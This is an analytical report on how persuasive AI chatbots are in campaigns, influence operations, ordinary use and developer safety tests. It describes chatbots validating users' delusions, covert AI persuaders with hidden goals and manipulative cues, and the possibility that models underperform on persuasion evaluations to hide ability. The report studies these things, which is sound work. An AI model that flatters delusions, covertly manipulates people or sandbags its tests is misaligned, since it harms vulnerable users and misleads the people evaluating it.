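American campaigns have tried AI chatbots on voters who had not asked to talk to them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that text voters using campaign-approved material. They can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used the technology. He called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted more voters to feel that someone was listening to them.

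Few of the voters targeted in two campaigns replied. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% responded, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that in a Wisconsin court race, an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million people whom a campaign group had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 responded.

A partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, gives a higher figure in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. He says that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also says the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts. Both sets of figures could be right if the firm sent each person roughly five to ten texts, which is plausible if the total includes follow-ups and the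 chatbot's replies.

Advertisements did no better than texts when researchers at Yale offered Facebook users a dollar to talk about politics with an AI. The advertisement reached 8,000 people, of whom 73 exchanged at least two rounds of messages, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*. Most of the 8,000 may have scrolled past without noticing the offer.

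The table shows what these response rates would imply if 21% of the people who engaged changed sides, as in the open conversations of Kalla's trial.

| Outreach | Share who engaged | People moved per 1,000 contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | 1.7% | 3.6 |
| Wisconsin court race | 0.9% | 1.9 |
| Vector Political | 5–10% | 10.5–21 |
| Yale's Facebook advertisement | 0.9% | 1.9 |

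In the first row, about 4 people in every 1,000 would change sides. That is probably too high, because some replies to a campaign text are just one word or a demand to stop. Counting only the people who stayed for an hour lowers the figure to between 4 and 7 in every 10,000. The 21% also comes from a question about policy, and preferences between candidates are much harder to change.

Numbers this size could matter in politics. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that human campaign contact before a general election persuades about one voter in 800, or 1.25 per 1,000. In Wisconsin, 21% of 10,000 responses would be 2,100 people, enough to decide a very close race. An AI campaign could probably gain most by getting more people to respond. Raising the response rate from 1.7% to Vector Political's 5–10% would multiply the total number of people persuaded by three to six, whereas doubling the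 share persuaded in a conversation would only double the total and would require a remarkable advance.

Getting more responses may be difficult, though. Many voters have begun to ignore campaign texts because they receive so many, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. If every campaign can send well-written texts at almost no cost, people may respond to even fewer. The startup's representative says some people write more when they know they are texting with an AI, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

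### Whether the election results count against AI persuasion

Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results. He reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and that Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. If the advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

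Polls miss for many other reasons, including wrong guesses about who will vote. Suppose these errors normally have a standard deviation of four points. A result four points better for the Democrats than the polls predicted is then about 7.6 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it gave Republicans a five-point boost. That is reasonably strong evidence against a very large effect. But if 4 people in every 1,000 had switched to the Republicans, the margin between the parties would have moved by only 0.8 points, and the same result is only 1.25 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it had this smaller one. We therefore can't tell from the polls whether AI had an effect of the size that the response rates suggest.

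A deeper problem with the inference is that spending on AI-generated advertisements doesn't measure the use of persuasive AI. A campaign may use AI to make a video cheaply, but the video is still an advertisement, and advertisements usually have small effects. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans also used AI to poll simulated voters, predict responses to advertisements and forecast public opinion. None of these uses involves a voter talking with a chatbot. Parsi is a Democrat, and the Wisconsin group supported a candidate on the liberal side, so Republicans, who spent more on AI videos, were not the only ones texting voters.

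AI-generated advertisements may have repelled voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study in which a foundation of American political consultants added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. Viewers distrusted a video significantly more when it had a disclaimer. If this distrust lost Republicans votes, their election result would be evidence about how voters view AI-made videos, but not about how well a chatbot argues.

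Early persuasion would also have shown up in the polls, so comparing polls with election results can detect only late changes, or changes among people pollsters failed to reach. Better evidence would come from a campaign that withheld its chatbot from a random group of voters and then compared how that group and the others voted.

### Foreign influence operations

Governments running covert influence campaigns have less reason than an American candidate to worry about honesty. OpenAI's first report on such operations, from 2024, described five that had used its models. According to Tadepalli, none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point scale for how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

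He also gives a more recent example. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, and he may well be right, but nobody measured their effect.

OpenAI's 2024 report is good evidence that fluent text alone doesn't attract an audience, but poor evidence about conversational AI in 2026. The models were older, and posting public comments is very different from holding a 14-minute conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite later reports that covert operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public. The 2024 report also covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and clumsy ones may be easier to catch.

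### Attention, trust and reach

Several writers conclude from this record that AI's success in experiments mostly disappears outside them. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer their attention, probably hold their beliefs weakly and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI persuasion is real but thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view someone already holds is hardest.

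Linch concludes that current AI is probably somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion, which he defines broadly enough to include capturing attention. He bases this mostly on how little AI persuasion he sees in the world, which he trusts more than the experiments, though with moderate uncertainty. By his definition, an AI that wins most conversations but can't start them isn't a very good persuader. Super-persuasion, as defined here, assumes that the conversation takes place, so the lack of visible effects is weaker evidence against it than against Linch's broader ability.

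Attention is the proposed obstacle with the strongest evidence. Response rates were low wherever anyone measured them, and the open conversations in Kalla's trial worked, while the covert chatbot failed with the same kinds of people. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the price of reaching people is included. Generating the messages costs very little, so most of the AI figure is presumably spent on reaching voters, which also suggests that attention is an obstacle.

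In a poll reported in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 14% of voters considered information from AI more accurate than information from candidates, 36% considered it less accurate, and another 36% thought neither was accurate. But general distrust of AI doesn't seem to protect people from being persuaded when they talk to one. In Tomaino's experiments, people argued back less and changed their minds more when they believed their partner was an AI.

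Knowing the persuader's motive may matter more than knowing that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot became less persuasive when people learned that it meant to persuade them. The study used GPT-5.6 Terra with the information strategy from the levers study, and presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. People can also see the sender's motive in a campaign text, whereas the AI in most laboratory experiments was told to hide its motive. But disclosure doesn't remove the effect, since the openly persuasive conversation in the eight-week trial still moved people by 21 points.

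Weakly held beliefs explain less of the gap than Tadepalli suggests. AI has shifted the views of people who believed conspiracy theories and people who preferred the opponent of the presidential candidate it promoted. However, these people were also volunteers, and their shifts were either smaller than the shifts on policy or measured differently.

Robb Willer, a sociologist at Stanford, offers a different reason for calm. According to Huxiu, he thinks human persuaders are already closer to the maximum possible persuasiveness than to the minimum, since people have studied persuasion for thousands of years. AI could then be 50% more persuasive than humans without the absolute difference being very large. If he is right, there would be a limit to how much AI could change the views of even a captive audience, so getting people's attention would not be the only obstacle.

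### Reasons the gap may close

One reply to these writers is that hardly anyone outside research has yet tried what the experiments did. Parsi's campaign used its chatbot largely to listen. The startup in Campaigns & Elections says it avoids deceiving people and mainly wants to help campaigns get their information across. The chatbots CBS News describes had to work from approved material, whereas the AI on Reddit could invent a life story. We can learn little from honest or half-hearted use about what a determined and dishonest user could achieve.

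Real-world evidence also lags behind the technology. Convos, an AI texting company, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that target. The experiments with expert humans finished in May, which left campaigns little time to act on them. The lag explains the lack of visible effects less well with each election that passes, but 2026 was the first election year in which many campaigns could have used such systems.

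People already bring political questions to AI, which is the most serious challenge to the idea of an attention bottleneck. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to stop a Republican candidate for mayor from reaching the second round. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than for Nithya Raman, a city council member. Nobody had to win this voter's attention or persuade her to trust the source, and she was about to vote, so the effect didn't have to last.

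Caucus AI estimates that 15% of voters would seek information from chatbots for the 2026 midterms. If one in twenty of them (an invented figure) changed their vote because of the answer, that would be 7.5 of every 1,000 voters. This is about twice as many as in the texting example, and nobody would have to send unwanted messages. The changes would shift the result only if the answers mostly favoured the same side.

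A developer could produce such a bias by deciding how its model answers, but campaigns can also influence the answers from outside. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research on a Senate race in Georgia, which found that chatbots repeatedly drew on the website of the Democrat, Jon Ossoff, because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labelled. Republicans had the advantage on the economy. Voters who consult a chatbot to avoid campaign messages may therefore receive some anyway, without the label that would make them wary.

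One experiment suggests that hidden steering can work when people ask for advice. According to Huxiu, an AI covertly recommended one of two books, and 68% of people chose it, 18 points more than an even split. Choosing a book matters far less than choosing a mayor, and few people have a settled preference between two books they haven't read. Local elections and ballot measures, which many voters know almost nothing about, may be more like choosing a book than a presidential race is.

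Kalla's trial is the best available evidence against this worry, because its covert chatbot was also an assistant that people used for their own purposes, and it had almost no effect over eight weeks. But the chatbot could argue about its one policy only when the subject came up, whereas a voter who asks how to vote has already raised it. A similar trial in the weeks before an election, with an analysis of the people who asked for voting advice, would test the effect on people who are already paying attention and trust the chatbot.

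## Case reports and records of ordinary use

Eight weeks with a covert persuader changed people's political views very little on average, but a few people could have changed greatly without affecting the average much. If long use of a chatbot led one person in 2,000 to lose touch with reality, a trial with about a thousand people in each group would more likely than not contain no such case. Evidence about these people comes instead from doctors and journalists, who have documented individual cases, and from developers and researchers, who have searched large records for signs of similar trouble.

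### Three cases

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto, had no history of mental illness when he began a long conversation with ChatGPT in May 2025. Over 21 days he spent 300 hours on it and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. ChatGPT helped him name the theory "chronoarithmics" and kept telling him it was groundbreaking. He averaged more than 14 hours a day, and his total time would fit about 1,300 of the conversations in the policy experiments.

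Brooks had doubts throughout. Futurism reports that he asked for an honest opinion of his ideas more than 50 times, and that when he asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT answered "Not even remotely crazy". According to Fortune (2025), another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free of the delusion. Gemini's answer may have been more useful because it didn't follow weeks of enthusiastic conversation. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is now suing OpenAI. His conversation with ChatGPT began days after OpenAI started to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update, so that update can't fully explain what happened.

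*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a young medical professional who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but had never had psychosis. According to Live Science, the chatbot mentioned "digital resurrection tools" one night and told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something". Doctors admitted her to hospital and gave her antipsychotic medication, and the delusions went away. Three months later she became psychotic again, after stopping the medication, going back to prescription stimulants and continuing her long chatbot sessions. Any of the three could have contributed to the relapse.

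*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a London man in his thirties who had no psychiatric history before he took a large dose of magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept for about five hours in total over six nights and talked at length with GPT-4o. He gave his doctors a transcript of the conversation. He believed that his brain had become perfect and that scientists should study it, and the chatbot told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lack insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care.

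After about a week, doctors detained him under mental health law. They treated him and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan, and he improved over the following weeks. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are more likely than the chatbot to have caused his illness. The chatbot had also given him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan.

The patient cited the chatbot's advice when he refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department, which is the clearest sign that the chatbot influenced a decision. But he also stopped taking the same drug weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his use of chatbots, so he might have refused it anyway.

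### Nineteen sets of chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers had a Gemini model label each one for behaviours such as delusional thinking or declarations of love. In a sample of 560 labels, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. It did worse on some rare behaviours. The researchers read all 133 messages it had flagged for violent thoughts and found that only 82 contained them.

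The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. All 19 people treated the chatbot as a person and expressed affection for it. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already more absorbed may be more likely to turn romantic.

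These percentages don't indicate how chatbots behave with most users. The 19 people volunteered because something had gone wrong, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions.

### How common the signs are

To estimate how often this happens, researchers need a sample they did not select for harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for ChatGPT users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic, searched conversations with its model Claude for signs that the AI might undermine people's judgement. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the health records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for psychosis that chatbot use had made worse.

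| Record | Sample | How cases were identified | Rate | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | Users active in a given week; no sampling details | OpenAI's own definitions and detection tools | 0.07% show possible psychosis or mania; 0.15% show possible heightened attachment | No error rate given; OpenAI accepts some false positives |
| Claude conversations | 1.5 million chosen at random, 12–19 December 2025 | One Claude model screened them and another rated severity | 0.076% had severe potential to distort beliefs about reality; 0.048% showed signs of actual distortion | Over 95% of ratings within one level of a human's; screening missed just over 10% of relevant conversations |
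| Vanderbilt patients | 215,712 people in mental health care, December 2022 to April 2026 | Keyword search, then two human raters | 0.013% had psychosis that chatbot use worsened | Raters agreed on 86.1% of classifications |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so by Platformer's calculation 0.07% is about 560,000 people. The attachment rate corresponds to 1.2 million people. Some people may be in both groups.

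Small detection errors matter a great deal when a condition is this rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.07% of users, and about 43% of the 560,000 people would be false alarms. The true figure could also be higher than OpenAI's if the detector misses many cases. Either way, the true figure includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT.

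Bergson and colleagues write that their figure, 0.013% of patients over more than three years, "converges" with OpenAI's figures, which include an estimate that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. The similarity means little, because a share of patients over several years isn't comparable to a share of messages. The hospital figure is also probably too low, since doctors can record a patient's chatbot use only if somebody mentions it.

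The Claude study has the clearest sampling method. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs on a four-point scale from none to severe. In the more serious conversations, they also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user adopting a conspiracy theory and then ending a relationship because of it. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), or about 720 of the 1.5 million.

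The narrow interval accounts only for sampling error, and the classifier's mistakes could easily matter more. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a "severe" rating as a match when a human would have chosen "moderate". Sharma and colleagues think their figure is probably a lower bound, since many people never return to tell the chatbot what they did. They also counted conversations rather than people, so someone who discussed the same delusion in ten chats could count ten times.

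In the worst conversations, Claude responded to stories of surveillance and persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users usually sought this validation and built on it, and in most of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, the distortion grew as they went on. Users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than others, even when they had apparently adopted a false belief. Training on this kind of feedback from simulated users had proved dangerous. Anthropic's standard reward model did not favour such conversations, but when the researchers used it to choose among up to 32 replies, the share of replies that undermined the user's judgement stayed about the same.

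### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Chatbots may also use persuasive techniques in ordinary conversations where the user only wants advice. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited five models for this in April 2026. They took questions from 40 Reddit posts on marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge, and simulated 6,000 conversations in which a language model played the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked the chatbots' replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

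Chatbots that had not been told to persuade used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of their 7,657 replies to Reddit posts, while people used at least one in 63.4% of 372 replies to the same posts. Two people had labelled 53 of the chatbots' replies to set a standard for Gemini. They agreed closely overall, with a kappa of 0.85 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but kappa fell to 0.60 when every technique counted equally, so labels for the rarer techniques are less reliable.

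The rate of almost 100% is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common technique, found in 68.9% of replies, was an appeal to logic. A reply would count if it gave a reason for its advice or encouraged someone who was depressed. The audit measured how often the models used these techniques. It can't show whether the techniques work, because no real person took part in the conversations.

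The more useful finding from Poungpeth and colleagues is that models' ordinary replies differ from their deliberate attempts to persuade. When the models were told to be persuasive, the share of replies that framed an issue favourably rose by 18.4 percentage points, and the share that encouraged the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7%. Experiments on deliberate persuasion may therefore be a poor guide to how chatbots influence people who only want advice.

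### Which came first

None of these records shows how many people would have become ill or attached without a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues compared their 28 cases with other patients, but all of those patients also had psychotic disorders. To find out whether chatbots cause psychosis, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use them, or randomly give some users a less agreeable version.

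People in these cases were often vulnerable before they turned to a chatbot. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors had already diagnosed and treated his psychosis when he began to spend most evenings alone with an AI. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 24 had previously received outpatient treatment. Raters judged that the chatbot had triggered new symptoms in only three patients and had amplified existing ones in 18. Seventeen were in their first psychotic episode, a larger share than in the comparison groups. This might mean that chatbots had set off the illness, but a first episode can also build up for some time before anyone diagnoses it, and a person in that state may be especially drawn to a chatbot because it is always available.

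Evidence about heavy use also leaves the cause unclear. The New York Times reports that when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may harm people, or people who are already unhappy may use chatbots more.

Both could be true, because a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other. The user suggests something slightly strange, the chatbot approves, and the user takes the approval as a reason to go further. Suppose each exchange raises a person's belief by 1% of its current level. A belief starting at 10 on a 100-point scale would reach only 10.7 after seven exchanges, a change that a persuasion experiment would probably not detect. After about 230 exchanges it would reach 100. Real beliefs don't grow so steadily, and friends, sleep or a second opinion usually interrupt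 the process. Still, the example shows how an effect too small to notice in one short conversation could become large over three weeks.

### Reinforcing a belief and installing one

Nearly all the evidence from case reports and records of ordinary use concerns reinforcing beliefs, which means strengthening or elaborating something a person already thinks, suspects or hopes. Super-persuasion requires the ability to install beliefs, which means leading a person to a view that someone else chose and that they had no inclination to hold. Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with users, and only rarely by inventing facts.

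Brooks is harder to classify because he does not seem to have started with a belief in a world-changing formula. He developed it during the conversation, but nobody had picked it for him, and ChatGPT was following his enthusiasm as much as feeding it. If he had begun by asking about his family tree, he might have spent the same three weeks coming to believe he was the heir to a throne. His case gives no reason to think that ChatGPT could have led him equally far towards an idea that bored or repelled him.

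The closest case to a chatbot instilling a new belief may be that of a 13-year-old girl in London. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports that a chatbot falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her parents found thousands of messages, which began three months before she arrived at hospital with delusions. However, she also had a fever and had not slept for a week, and doctors were investigating physical causes. She may also have wanted to hear both of the chatbot's claims.

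The cases show that some people's beliefs can change enormously during conversations with a system that nobody told to persuade them. Becoming convinced that the fate of the world depends on you is a far greater change than moving 14 points on a policy question. But the rates, such as one case in every 2,000 Claude conversations, don't measure how often a deliberate attempt to persuade would succeed. About 40% of those conversations were about software development, where there was usually no belief to distort.

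Nobody chose the target belief in advance in any of the cases described here. In a true case of super-persuasion, someone would write down the target view before the conversation, perhaps after drawing it at random from a list that included views the participant found absurd. The participant would be rested, sober and in good mental health. The AI would persuade them, and most other people, in one conversation rather than over three weeks.

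## Tests that developers and outside evaluators run

Before releasing a new model, some developers check whether it is dangerously persuasive. They need a threshold, written in advance, at which they would add safeguards, and an experiment that shows how close the model is to it. Nobody has a score for persuasion as simple as the one for hacking, where a developer can give a model a series of break-ins to attempt and count how many it completes. The result of a persuasion check therefore depends heavily on how the developer words the threshold and which experiment it chooses.

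### How Google DeepMind words its threshold

Google DeepMind bases its safety rules on critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. It added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, in the third version of the rules (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1, published in April 2026 as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), kept the wording. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in "identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, and if this would reasonably lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

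"Systematically" rules out occasional luck and "substantially" rules out small shifts, but the definition gives no numerical threshold for either. Commercial models already move people by about 14 points on policy questions, and the definition doesn't make clear whether that is substantial. The words "and behavior" require a change in what people do as well as in their opinions. "Additional" is clearer because a footnote defines it as more harm than would occur without generative AI.

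The requirement of severe harm is the hardest to apply because staff have to do more than measure how persuasive the model is. They also have to estimate who would misuse it, how many people they would reach and what those people would then do. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory and says its risk assessments in general often involve some subjective analysis.

The threshold differs from super-persuasion in that it covers only the contexts the company has identified and allows the persuader many conversations. A model that could persuade large numbers of savers to invest in a fraudulent fund over several weeks might reach the threshold even if it could not change anyone's religion in an afternoon.

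The company sets a lower "alert threshold" to avoid discovering too late that a model has reached a critical level. A model that crosses it gets a closer assessment, which may lead to new safeguards. If staff decide the model is still far from the critical level, they may instead move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but outsiders would need to see both values to judge whether it was.

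Version 3.1 also introduced lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels cover weapons, and AI that might escape human control, but not manipulation. A new version of an existing model gets a full assessment only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement that it was safe. Staff judge this growth partly by the model's performance on general benchmarks. This could miss a change in persuasiveness, since one update to GPT-4o made it 3.5 points more persuasive, apparently without making the model larger.

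### Nine experiments in three countries

Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its manipulation tests for its models on experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. The nine experiments used Gemini 3 Pro and covered public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India.

In the policy experiments, people considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in Britain, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose a supplement for a problem such as poor sleep, either a stronger one or one with fewer side effects. The researchers invented the funds and the supplements.

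As a control, about a third of the participants read the one-sided cards. The others exchanged at least five messages with the AI, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. For half of these people, the researchers also told the AI to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

Afterwards, participants could act on their views by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. They could also give up part of a real bonus to support a campaign group, invest in their chosen funds or obtain a trial of the supplement. At the end, the researchers explained that the groups and investments were also fictitious.

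The table converts the study's counts into percentages. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards. "Became firmer" covers everyone else and means they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The odds ratios are for the AI instructed to use the cues, relative to the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with hidden goal | AI also told to use cues | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
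|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: became firmer | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy: would sign petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: became firmer | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
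| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: became firmer | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The AI changed beliefs much more than behaviour. Its only statistically significant effect on spending was in finance. Even there, people may not have been following the AI, because they invested the bonus in whatever strategy they had finally chosen, whether or not the AI had promoted it. Talking about funds may just have made them more confident.

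### Why one domain doesn't predict another

The AI was most manipulative in finance and least in health, judging by the odds ratios. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a test in one domain can't replace a test in another, and they recommend testing a model in every domain where people are likely to rely on it for serious decisions.

The conclusion is sensible, but much of the difference comes from the cards. They worked best in health, where the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Among people who already leaned the AI's way, 59% became firmer in their view in health and 49% in finance, which reverses the order of the odds ratios. The raw percentages aren't a fair ranking either, because they include people who would have changed their answers anyway. A neutral control group in every domain would make the domains much easier to compare.

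The model may also have behaved differently when discussing health. On a five-point scale, people who talked to the AI without the cue instruction rated its knowledge at 2.78 in health and 4.32 in policy, and they found it more repetitive in health. The researchers suspect that safeguards on medical subjects made its replies stiffer. If so, the health result reflects the safeguards as well as the ability, which is a problem for a threshold defined by what a model could do without safeguards.

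Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American results differed from each other in only five of 12. Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions and spend money in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them became firmer in their views. These comparisons cover how often people did each thing, not how much more often they did it after talking to the AI than after reading the cards, so Indian participants may have been more willing to sign and spend whether or not they had talked to the AI.

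### Manipulative tactics and success

The policy experiments suggest that counting a model's manipulative cues can't replace measuring people's beliefs, though counting would cost developers much less. Telling the model to use the cues made them much more common but didn't significantly change how many people switched sides.

Individual cues also had mixed associations with success. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No cue was associated with signing or donating. These associations are weak evidence about what the cues do, because the AI chose when to use them and may, for example, have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

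The counting was also unreliable. The language model that searched for cues was correct on about 95% of the clear examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with ordinary people's labels on only 57% of harder examples. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the harder examples agreed with the model only slightly more often than chance. Such errors make conversations with and without a cue look more alike than they are, which could hide a real effect.

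Outside policy, the cue instruction made people significantly more likely to become firmer in their views on finance and health, and to change sides on health. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't tell whether the AI succeeded on the other topics by using more of them. When the AI didn't get the instruction, it was also told not to deceive anyone, which may have made it less persuasive.

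### What Google DeepMind concluded about its models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains the first published decision under the new threshold. The company recruited 610 people in Britain, of whom 189 read cards and 421 talked to an AI that had been instructed to persuade and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the cards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to persuade. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level and was not near the alert threshold.

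The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable improvement. If each model talked to 421 people, half of whom began on the opposing side, and about half of those changed sides, the margin of error on the difference between the models would be about 10 percentage points. If every generation improved by five points and the company compared it only with the previous one, several improvements in a row could go unnoticed.

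All the participants lived in Britain, and the behaviours measured were signing a petition and donating to a cause. By the reasoning of Akbulut and colleagues, such a result is weak evidence of how persuasive a model would be in India or on financial advice. In the conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues, the same model, which was allowed to lie, moved undecided people 16 points towards a conspiracy theory, a subject outside Google DeepMind's three domains.

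Google DeepMind was more open about its hacking test. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. The company then tested it on 13 challenges that were more realistic. The model completed none of them, so the company decided that the model had not reached the critical level. Readers can follow that reasoning and disagree with it. For manipulation, the report doesn't give the alert threshold, so readers can't tell how far below it the model scored.

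Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. This is useful evidence about what the model will write, but the testers did not measure whether its replies would persuade anyone.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 11 pages to the assessment against the manipulation threshold, compared with about three for the whole subject of manipulation a year earlier. The part on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has a section on whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. The part on manipulation has no separate section on this, although a model could hide its persuasiveness by arguing badly. The chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on weapons and hacking but none on manipulation.

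### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI had a persuasion threshold almost two years before Google DeepMind did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and autonomous AI, with four levels of risk for each. A model would reach the highest level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. This is close to super-persuasion, but more demanding in that it requires action.

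OpenAI's best-known test used posts from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where researchers in Zurich ran their covert trial. Paid raters scored a model's replies alongside human ones without knowing which were which. The model's percentile was the probability that a random reply from it would score higher than a random human reply. In late 2024 OpenAI placed its o1 model between the 80th and 90th percentiles and treated anything above the 95th as clearly superhuman.

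A score like this is easy to produce, but it is weak evidence of how many people a model could persuade. The test didn't measure whether the raters changed their own views, and the model never had to answer an objection. The human arguments also varied in quality, since anyone can post on Reddit. And percentiles stop at 100, so a model slightly better than every user might get almost the same score as one that could persuade nearly anyone.

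In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It had decided to track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and it judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

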